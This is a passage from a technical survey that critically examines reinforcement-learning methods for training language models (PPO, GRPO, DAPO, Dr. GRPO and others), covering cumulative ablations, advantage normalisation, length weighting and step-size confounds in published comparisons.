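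At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO, and supervised fine-tuning alone dropped to last place among the trained models. Li attributes the reversal mainly to model size and partly to answer formatting. Another possible explanation is that the best settings differ between model sizes. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) trained DPO on a dense grid of settings across several sizes of one model family and concludes that the learning rate and $\beta$ need tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation. The loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor predictor of which settings worked best on downstream benchmarks, so a researcher who tunes every method by that loss may still compare the methods at suboptimal settings.

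The gap between online and offline training holds up better in Li's data. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO, with standard deviations of about 0.6 across seeds. But this lead was confined to the kind of problem used in training. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods Li compared were within 0.54 points of each other, and the GRPO variant came fourth.

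## Stabilisation suites shipped with new algorithms

The PPO paper did not mention most of the nine additions in its code. Papers on newer algorithms for language models tend to describe such additions, which makes them easier to copy, but readers still have to work out which ones raised the score. One of the most popular of these algorithms is DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization). Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced it in *DAPO* (March 2025) and released their code and training data.

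The DAPO project grew out of a failure to match DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning result on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model (one with no training beyond pre-training). DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American school mathematics competition, but the DAPO team's first GRPO run reached only 30%. With the full suite, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The rise from 30% to 50% happened within one codebase, so it is stronger evidence for the suite than the 3-point lead over DeepSeek, where the data and software also differed. For example, the DAPO team rewrote its training problems so that every answer is an integer, as in AIME.

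### What each trick changes

*Clip-Higher* raises PPO's upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. It targets entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes so predictable that the answers in a group are nearly identical. The usual bound limits a token's growth in proportion to its old probability. A token at 1% stops contributing to the weight update once its probability passes 1.2%, while a token at 90% would have to pass 108%, so the bound never applies to it. Rare tokens that might start a new line of reasoning therefore become more likely only slowly. If the bound held exactly, a token would need 13 batches to climb from 1% to 10% under the old setting and 10 under the new one.

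The higher bound has no effect on tokens with a negative advantage, or on tokens that already had a probability above 83% (1/1.2). Like any clip, it also has no effect when each batch is used for only one update, applied to the same policy that generated it. DAPO splits each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 updates, so clipping can affect every update except the first.

*Dynamic sampling*, used in DAPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples new questions until the batch is full. Such groups add nothing to the reward gradient, so without this step a batch of 512 questions may contain far fewer useful ones, which makes the gradient noisier. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For 16 answers, this is 0.003% at $p = 0.5$, 44% at $p = 0.95$ and 85% at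 $p = 0.99$. Dynamic sampling therefore has almost no effect on questions of medium difficulty, but its effect grows as the model masters its training set.

The filter reduces the noise in an update but barely changes its average direction. Let $g$ be the reward gradient from one randomly drawn question. Because $g$ is zero whenever the filter rejects the group,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{kept}\,] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{P(\text{kept})}.$$

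Dynamic sampling increases the size of the average update but not its direction, which hardly matters with AdamW. It therefore resembles training with a larger batch, and the natural comparison is GRPO with the same number of rollouts. If dynamic sampling rejects half of all groups, it generates twice as many rollouts per training step as plain GRPO, so comparing the two at equal steps favours dynamic sampling.

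The *token-level loss* gives every token in a group equal weight, whereas GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. The team introduced it because GRPO penalised gibberish and repetition in very long answers too weakly, and answers kept getting longer. The two losses are the same when all answers in a group have the same length.

The remaining two tricks concern answers that run into the length limit. The software cuts such an answer off before it reaches a result, and perfectly sound reasoning then earns the same reward as a mistake. *Overlong filtering* leaves truncated answers out of the loss. The *soft length penalty* starts before the limit, by adding a second term to the reward of 1 or −1 for correctness:

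$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Filtering has an effect only when answers hit the length limit, and the penalty applies only when they exceed 16,384 tokens.

These tricks can interfere with each other. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct but one is too long. The length penalty gives that answer a lower reward and hence a negative advantage. Dynamic sampling then discards the whole group because it filters on correctness alone, so the penalty has no effect on the update.

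### What a cumulative table can show

The team added the tricks to GRPO one after another and reported the AIME 2024 score at each step:

| | Score | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

It is tempting to read the last column as each trick's contribution. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, read it this way when they cite these results as evidence that dynamic sampling contributes the most. But an increment depends on what was already in the recipe. If $f(S)$ is the score with a set of tricks $S$, the effect of adding trick $i$ is

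$$\Delta_i(S) = f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S),$$

and the table gives this for only one $S$ per trick, namely the tricks in the rows above it. The increments would add up to 20 in any order, but they could divide those 20 points quite differently. Suppose overlong filtering and the soft penalty would each add 6 points alone and 9 together, since both deal with truncation. Whichever came first would get credit for 6 points and the other for 3. The credit for PPO's lead over TRPO on Walker2d shifted with the order in the same way.

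The table covers six of the 32 possible combinations of the five tricks. Its two largest increments have different baselines: overlong filtering added 6 points to plain GRPO, while dynamic sampling added 8 points to a run that already had the other four tricks. The full suite would therefore lose those 8 points without dynamic sampling. Removing each trick in turn from the full recipe, as the later ScaleRL study did, measures every trick in the same way, but only in combination with all the others. The table has no row for the KL penalty, which DAPO drops.

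The smaller increments could also easily be due to chance, though the 20-point total is probably too large for that. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and three of the five increments are smaller than that. The team averaged over 32 answers per problem, which makes a finished model's score more stable but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. *DAPO* reports no repeated runs, although it warns that minor variations in data and settings can grow into large deviations during training.

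### The same tricks on other models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested many of these tricks separately in a single software framework, starting from the same baseline, the PPO loss without a critic. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version (further trained to follow instructions and reason). The training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems, and the tests were six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

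Clip-Higher slowed the aligned models' loss of entropy and raised their accuracy, but it barely changed the base models' entropy and sometimes lowered their accuracy. One reason is that the base models had a clipping rate of only about 0.3%, so raising the bound seldom had any effect. The training settings may also have contributed, because each round of 1,024 rollouts seems to have been used for very few updates, compared with 16 in DAPO. That difference could explain why Clip-Higher preserved a base model's entropy in DAPO.

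The best upper bound for clipping also varied. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 1.32, the highest value Liu and colleagues tried, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28. They describe an apparent "scaling law" for the smaller model, but the evidence is limited to a few settings on one model size. Their analysis of individual tokens is more informative. With the usual bound, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. With the higher bound, it mostly affected "is", "the" and commas.

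The token-level loss showed the opposite pattern. It helped the 8-billion-parameter base model, especially on hard problems, but the aligned model usually learned faster and ended higher when every answer had equal weight. A paper that tests both tricks together on one model may therefore report only the combined effect of a helpful change and a harmful one.

Overlong filtering helped substantially at a length limit of 8,000 tokens but very little at 20,000. Many of the answers truncated at 8,000 tokens were proper reasoning that needed more space, while most of those truncated at 20,000 were endless repetition that offered little to learn from. This seems to conflict with the DAPO table, in which filtering added 6 points at a limit of about 20,000 tokens. Both results might be right, since a 32-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems may more often need long answers to reason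 properly, but the 6-point gain is not a sound basis for predicting the effect of filtering in general.

Liu and colleagues then combined the two tricks that had worked best on base models, and called the result Lite PPO. It uses the token-level loss and normalises advantages with the group's mean and the whole batch's standard deviation. On both sizes of base model, its accuracy curves rise above those of GRPO and of DAPO, which has five tricks. On the smaller model, the curves for GRPO and DAPO peak and then collapse.

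The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks in the plots. The shaded bands show how much each curve oscillates around its own moving average over 11 steps. They resemble error bars but contain no information about variation between seeds, and the published configuration lists only one seed, 42. Liu and colleagues also chose the two tricks based on results from these same models and benchmarks, which gives Lite PPO an advantage it might lose on a new model. The experiments do support the more modest claim that a trick can help one kind of model and do nothing for another, since that pattern recurs across several datasets and tests.

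### A plain recipe that keeps up

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, tested whether stabilisation suites are essential by training two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models without a full suite. They used GRPO with fixed settings throughout and no dynamic sampling, length penalty or staged training. The recipe still keeps Clip-Higher, omits the KL penalty, and uses DAPO's training problems and answer-checker.

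On the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the plain recipe raised accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks from 37.7% to 54.9% in 4,380 steps. ProRL-V2, which trained the same starting model in nine stages with changing settings, reached 53.1% with about twice the computation. On the second model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, the plain recipe reached 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for QuestA, which adds partial solutions to the questions as hints. Because the recipes also differ in data and length limits, leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points are too small to establish that the plain recipe is better. But even if it only ties, most of the additional techniques in the elaborate recipes were unnecessary for reaching that score.

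He and colleagues also added two standard tricks to the recipe on the first model. The unmodified recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. With a soft length penalty on the last 4,000 tokens before the limit, accuracy levelled off at 50%. When they also added a more lenient answer-checker, meant to stop correct answers from being scored zero, it levelled off at 45%. Entropy stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 in the unmodified run but fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in both modified runs, so the penalty may have pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored enough.

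In the DAPO table, the same kind of penalty added 3 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in model, model size, length limit and the other tricks used, but they do show that the penalty's effect isn't fixed. In their cumulative ablation, He and colleagues never tried the lenient checker without the penalty, so the checker's 5-point loss could be specific to a policy that had already lost its entropy. Each recipe also has only one curve, and 5 points on AIME amount to one and a half problems.

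The curves separated only after about 2,000 steps. Liu and colleagues' configuration stops at 500 steps, and Gan and colleagues trained for 200, so neither experiment could have detected an effect that appears this late.

### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on one small model

A direct comparison appeared in December 2025. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with all three algorithms on the Countdown game, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target number. Besides GSM8K and MATH, the tests covered mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro):

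| | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

DAPO comes first or ties for first everywhere, but most of the gaps are small. On GSM8K, it leads GRPO by 2.5 points. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the errors are independent. Lian reports no repeated seeds or error bars. The comparison also changes several things at once, including the KL penalty, which only the PPO and GRPO runs had.

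Dynamic sampling, which gave the largest increment in the DAPO table, did not help in Lian's experiment. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with the filter improved less than the run without it. The filter also made each step take over 25% longer. Lian's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a question and leave only inferior ones to learn from. DAPO's filter cannot do that, because it keeps or discards whole groups. Either Lian's filter differs from DAPO's and the result does not apply to DAPO, or the filters are the same and the explanation is wrong. If they are the same, the filter more likely failed to help because a small model on a narrow task already produced enough groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

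Lian's best "DAPO" thus lacks one of the two techniques in the algorithm's name. Such omissions are fairly common. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which trains models to understand short video dramas, also uses DAPO without dynamic sampling. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, adopts dynamic sampling and the token-level loss and drops the KL penalty, but does not list Clip-Higher among the techniques it borrows. A paper that reports a gain "over DAPO" needs to specify which parts of DAPO its baseline included.

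### Which side of the comparison gets the suite

Researchers who build a new method on an existing suite have to decide whether to give the suite to the comparison method too. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, gave it to both. SPELL is a form of self-play for long documents, in which one model writes questions, answers them and judges the answers. The comparison method is ordinary RLVR on about 3,000 questions that a stronger model wrote about the same documents. Both methods used the token-level loss and dynamic sampling, with no KL penalty and otherwise identical hyperparameters. Both also made a single update per batch, so clipping was inactive and Clip-Higher would have had no effect.

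The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 11.5 on six long-document tests, compared with 18.5 after ordinary RLVR and 24.2 after SPELL. SPELL's gain was 12.7 points over the base model and 5.7 over RLVR in the matched comparison. Those 5.7 points cannot come from DAPO's tricks, but they could come from the reward rather than from self-play as a whole, since SPELL's reward accepts correct paraphrases while RLVR's requires the reference answer to appear word for word.

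Sometimes a paper doesn't make clear which runs had the stabilisers. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a language model for phones and other small devices, trained with most of DAPO's tricks. The developers also generate long answers in chunks spread over several training steps, so that one slow answer doesn't hold up the rest. Because different versions of the policy then write different parts of an answer, the developers add four more stabilisers, including a filter for garbled text and a KL penalty with a regularly refreshed reference model. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the score on AIME 2024 was 34.8%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary generation, but the report does not specify whether the ordinary run had those extra stabilisers that also work without chunks. This omission matters little because the developers' main claim is about speed, and the chunks cut the time per step by 41%.

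Gan and colleagues provide a clear case of a suite on one side only. Their algorithm, DA3PO, is DAPO with one change: on questions that the model answers correctly less than half the time, it doubles the advantage of the correct answers. The headline comparison is with GRPO, which has none of DAPO's tricks. Fortunately they also ran DAPO itself, which makes it possible to split the lead, here in average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

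| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.68% | 37.74% |
| DAPO | 34.55% | 41.49% |
| DA3PO | 39.63% | 46.89% |
| DA3PO's lead over GRPO | 5.95 | 9.15 |
| Part due to DAPO's suite | 0.87 | 3.75 |
| Part due to the doubled advantage | 5.08 | 5.40 |

On the larger model, 41% of the lead over GRPO comes from the DAPO suite, which Gan and colleagues did not invent. Without the DAPO row, the new idea would also appear to work much better on the larger model, although its own contribution is nearly the same on both. The suite added 0.87 points on the smaller model and 3.75 on the larger, compared with 20 in the original DAPO experiment.

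The matched lead of about 5 points also has problems. Gan and colleagues tried multipliers of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and chose 2 after seeing the test benchmark results. With 2.5, the lead over DAPO falls to 1.8 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one. They also report the best checkpoint of each run and do not report repeated seeds.

Gan and colleagues' theoretical case for the multiplier is weaker than it looks. They prove that dynamic sampling multiplies the expected advantage of a correct answer by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of a wrong answer by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. For a hard question with $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92. The second factor is larger only because the filter drops wrong answers whose advantage was zero, which raises the average magnitude of those that remain. Every advantage in a surviving group stays the same, and the positive and negative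 ones still cancel, so the filter does not penalise any individual wrong answer more heavily. If doubling the advantage of rare correct answers helps, it is probably for some other reason, and it might help plain GRPO just as much. Gan and colleagues note that the multiplier could be added to GRPO, but they did not run that combination, which would complete a two-by-two design like the one for PPO and TRPO.

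## Advantage normalisation and loss weighting

DA3PO doubles some advantages, which changes how much particular answers count in an update. GRPO already applies two such weights, since it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of each answer. Several separately named algorithms differ from GRPO mainly in these two divisors. Changing a divisor shifts weight between questions or answers, but it also changes the size of the whole update, and a comparison at a single learning rate does not separate the two effects.

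### The group-standard-deviation identity

Suppose that $k$ of a question's $G$ answers are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $s=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Write $\bar u_+$ for the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the correct answers, and $\bar u_-$ for the same average over the wrong ones. If the program only subtracts the mean, each correct answer has an advantage of $1-k/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$. The question then contributes

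$$\frac1G\Big[k\Big(1-\frac kG\Big)\bar u_+-(G-k)\frac kG\,\bar u_-\Big]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}(\bar u_+-\bar u_-)=s^2(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

Dividing the advantages by $s$, as GRPO does, leaves $s(\bar u_+-\bar u_-)$. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the group-standard-deviation identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") omits the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, together with a change to the length weighting. The identity leaves out length weighting and the KL penalty, and it is exact only for the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect.

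DAPO's dynamic sampling removes unanimous groups, whose terms were already zero because $s=0$. Bay and Yearick present this filter as a third way of handling $s$, although the remaining groups are still weighted by $s$. They also used Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

The factor of 7/8 between subtracting the group mean and RLOO, for groups of eight, has a simple general form. If $b_i$ is the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, the group's rewards add up to $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so

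$$r_i-\text{mean}=r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

With three correct answers out of eight, a correct answer has an RLOO advantage of 1 − 2/7 = 0.714 and a mean-centred advantage of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. For every answer in a group of $G$, the RLOO advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the mean-centred one, so multiplying the learning rate of the mean-centred method by this factor makes the two equivalent. If a paper reports that Dr. GRPO beats RLOO, the gain has to come from something else, such as length weighting, clipping or noise.

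The division by $s$ is different because it varies between questions. Take a hard question with one correct answer out of eight and a medium one with four, and assume that $\bar u_+-\bar u_-$ is equally long for both:

| | Weight at $k=1$ | Weight at $k=4$ | Sum | Hard question's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO ($s$) | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0.831 | 40% |
| Dr. GRPO ($s^2$) | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 30% |

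GRPO gives the hard question a larger share, and its total is 2.3 times as large. An easy question with seven correct answers gets the same weights as the hard one. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias towards very easy and very hard questions. The name is slightly misleading, because the evenly split question still gets the largest update under GRPO, though by a smaller margin.

Whether this weighting is a fault depends on the goal. For large groups, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate $p$, while GRPO follows $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO therefore multiplies a small improvement by 4.6 on a question with a 5% success rate and by 2 on a question with a 50% success rate. Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every question.

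With very large groups, Big-Math questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, because these questions often produce groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. The reweighting looks fairly modest at the group sizes people use.

In the same simulation, Bay and Yearick trained on 6,000 questions for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. They attribute this difference to the difficulty weighting. However, each simulated question had its own one-parameter policy, so giving a question more weight simply meant taking a larger step on it. GRPO's step is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's in every mixed group, because $s$ never exceeds 0.5, and they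 describe no change in the learning rate to compensate. Dr. GRPO might have done just as well with a higher learning rate.

### Step size, Adam and gradient clipping

For any single question, GRPO and Dr. GRPO move the weights in the same direction by different amounts. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) treats this as a difference in effective learning rate, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division by $s$ as an adaptive step size.

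A change in step size can easily be mistaken for a better algorithm. The method with larger steps gets further when the learning rate is too low for either method to finish in the allotted steps, while the method with smaller steps does better when the learning rate is high enough to make training unstable. Tuning the learning rate for each method could remove or reverse either result. Step size can also improve one metric while worsening another, because a policy that has moved less tends to keep more of the starting model's variety, which helps pass@k at large $k$.

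The optimiser cancels much of the factor of 2.3 in the example above. Adam, the basis of AdamW, keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and changes each weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt v$. If a new loss multiplies every gradient by a constant $c$, both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are multiplied by $c$ and the step stays the same.

Adam does not change the relative weights inside a batch, because the program adds up the gradients before passing them to Adam. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) demonstrates this with forecasting models trained on three data sources of different scales. Adam made training faster and more stable, but it did not change which source dominated. The models also still learned the sources at different speeds when the experimenters matched the size of the gradients. In the two-question example,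 the hard question's share would still be 40% under GRPO and 30% under Dr. GRPO.

Adam is also slow to cancel a factor that changes during training. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, $v$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than many of these training runs. If every gradient suddenly halved late in a long run, then 100 steps later $v$ would still be at 93% of its old value, and the updates would be 52% of their old size. Gradients shrink more gradually as a model learns to answer its questions. Both $s$ and $s^2$ fall, but $s^2$ falls faster, so Dr. GRPO's updates shrink more than GRPO's. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* suggests that GRPO's updates may shrink too little and overshoot as the success rate approaches 1, which might explain why accuracy sometimes stalls just below that level.

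Gradient clipping, which caps a gradient's norm, can make a constant factor in the loss matter when Adam alone would have cancelled it. If two batches have gradient norms of 0.4 and 0.8 and the threshold is 1, neither is clipped, and the second counts twice as much as the first. If a new loss multiplies both gradients by 2.3, the norms become 0.92 and 1.84, clipping cuts the larger one to 1, and the second batch counts only 9% more. A constant factor also matters when it scales only one term of the loss. Doubling the advantages without changing the KL coefficient halves the relative strength of the KL penalty, and Adam does not undo this change.

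*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two runs that differ in both the normalisation and the scale of the advantages. Both subtracted the group's mean reward, but one then divided by the group's standard deviation and the other multiplied by 6. The second run improved faster and reached higher rewards, which the paper attributes to leaving out the division. The rewards were graded scores instead of 0 or 1. For rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best answer's advantage is 1.22 with the division and 3.0 with the factor of 6. For rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, it is still 1.22 with the division but 0.3 with the factor of 6. It seems reasonable to give such small differences less weight, but the result could also come from the larger steps on groups with widely spread rewards. A third run, with the division and a tuned learning rate, would help distinguish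 these explanations.

### Statistics from the group or from the batch

REINFORCE++, an algorithm from 2025, normalises advantages over the whole batch, while many PPO implementations normalise them over each minibatch. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small minibatch gives noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation, which is one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

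When the questions with $k=1$ and $k=4$ share one batch, 5 of the 16 answers are correct, so the mean reward is 0.313 and the standard deviation is 0.464. Normalising with these values gives every correct answer an advantage of 1.48 and every wrong one −0.67, whichever question it belongs to. The eight advantages for the hard question add up to −3.2 and those for the medium question to +3.2, whereas under GRPO each group's advantages add up to zero. A baseline shared by all questions introduces almost no bias in a large batch, but it tends to add noise because it ignores how hard each question is. Unanimous groups also start to contribute to the update.

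A variant of REINFORCE++ instead subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation, as Lite PPO does. The hard question then has a weight of 0.109/0.464 = 0.24 and the medium one 0.250/0.464 = 0.54. Their ratio is the same as under Dr. GRPO because both are divided by the same number. This normalisation therefore amounts to Dr. GRPO with a step size that varies from batch to batch, and the two should behave similarly under Adam.

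In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues subtracted the batch mean from the rewards and compared training with and without dividing by the batch standard deviation. When nearly all rewards in a batch were equal, the small divisor inflated the advantages and made training unstable, and omitting the division solved the problem. If 99% of answers are correct, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division makes every advantage about ten times as large. Since all questions in the batch share this divisor, the instability comes from step size and not from a difficulty bias. When rewards stayed varied, the division made little difference.

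### Three ways to weight length

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the plain policy gradient adds up the token gradients without dividing by length. GRPO's per-answer average and DAPO's token-level loss both depart from this, while Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. For a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and a constant of 3,000, the weights are:

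| | Each token of the short answer | Each token of the long answer | Short answer's share | Sum of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-answer average (GRPO) | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 50% | 1 |
| Per-token average (DAPO) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 9% | 1 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 9% | 0.18 |

Within this group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO distribute the weight identically and differ only in scale. Their weighting can still differ between groups. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) derives that averaging over a group's tokens divides the summed gradient by the mean answer length, which is 550 tokens here. A question whose answers average 5,500 tokens would have a divisor ten times as large. If the program instead averages over the tokens of the whole batch, all questions share one divisor and only the step size varies.

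Under GRPO's rule, each token of the short answer gets a push ten times as large as each token of the long one. If both answers are correct, the push is upwards, which favours brevity. If both are wrong, it is downwards, which makes long wrong answers relatively more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues described this length bias in March 2025. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account and reports that a fine-tuning method that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers.

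Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five test benchmarks substantially shorter. Accuracy was similar, so the main benefit was fewer tokens. Because the comparison removed both divisors at once, it alone does not show how much of the change came from the length rule.

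Their best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, is weaker evidence for the algorithm because it corresponds to 13 of 30 problems and the competing models came from other projects with different training data and prompts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source PPO codebases they examined, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The code divides the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the practice came from pre-training, where every text fills a fixed length and the divisor is constant. A paper that compares "PPO" with Dr. GRPO in one of these codebases may therefore be measuring the effect of dividing by length, which is not part of PPO as published.

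Length bias probably explains only part of why reasoning models write longer answers as they train. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured both models' answers to 500 MATH questions. The average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold. Length bias alone should have lengthened wrong answers and shortened correct ones, so most of the growth seems to have another cause. The trained model also solves harder questions, which need longer answers, but this is unlikely to account for a factor of eight.

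*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* gives a reason to keep a length divisor. It derives that the step size should shrink in proportion to answer length, and offers this as the reason GRPO's length normalisation stabilises training in practice. With a constant divisor, the raw gradient can grow as answers get longer, and Adam corrects for this only gradually. Dr. GRPO may therefore remove a bias but introduce a drifting step size. Researchers comparing the two rules would need to record update sizes to know which effect mattered.

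### A control with a lower learning rate

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, included a run designed to control for step size. Their method multiplies each advantage by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, which reduces the weight of questions the model mostly gets right. They set $\gamma=0.5$ and calculated that this shrinks advantages to 68% of their usual size on average, assuming that all success rates are equally common. They then trained ordinary GRPO with its learning rate reduced from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $0.68\times10^{-6}$. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and over three tests from other areas:

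| | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other pass@1 | Other pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

On mathematics, F-GRPO raises pass@256 by 6.2 points, while plain GRPO with a lower learning rate raises it by 5.1. Without this control, readers would probably have credited the new weighting with the whole gain. On the other tests, F-GRPO gains 7.4 points, while the lower learning rate gains only 2.0 and slightly reduces pass@1. Plyusov and colleagues conclude that a smaller scale does not fully account for their gains. These numbers fit that conclusion, though on mathematics the remaining difference is only 1.1 points.

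The low-learning-rate run is an imperfect control for F-GRPO. The experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels a constant reduction in the advantages, so F-GRPO's steps were probably larger than those of the control. The factor by which F-GRPO scales the advantages also shrinks as the model improves, from 0.71 for a question with a 50% success rate to 0.35 for one with seven correct answers out of eight. F-GRPO therefore resembles a learning rate that decays during training, and a constant lower rate does not control for that. Matching the measured size of the updates throughout training would be a stricter test.

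Several unrelated changes had similar effects on the maths score. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO raised pass@256 to 72.0, and adding an entropy bonus raised it to 69.5. Using two answers per question instead of eight gave 75.0 but lowered pass@1 to 36.2. Plyusov and colleagues point out that the answers in such small groups are often all right or all wrong, so the policy changes slowly. The untrained base model scored 70.5 on pass@256. Many of these interventions may help pass@256 only by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, in which case plain GRPO at the default learning rate is too easy to beat on this metric.

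F-GRPO's weighting improved maths pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, by 3.9 points on average, while pass@1 held steady or rose. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but the run with the lower learning rate covered only one of the nine combinations.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

An extreme form of reweighting gives correct answers no weight at all. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its wrong answers less likely, and compared this with GRPO and with training on correct answers alone. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256:

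| | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |

Wrong-only training scores slightly below GRPO at pass@1 on all three tests and above it at pass@256. On AIME and AMC23, its pass@256 lead is one problem each.

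Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran a similar comparison on science questions, replacing the group mean in GRPO with a constant baseline. A baseline of 0 gives wrong answers an advantage of zero, so the model learns only from correct ones, while a baseline of 1 makes it learn only from wrong ones. With either 8 or 1,024 training questions, both versions performed about as well as standard GRPO at pass@1.

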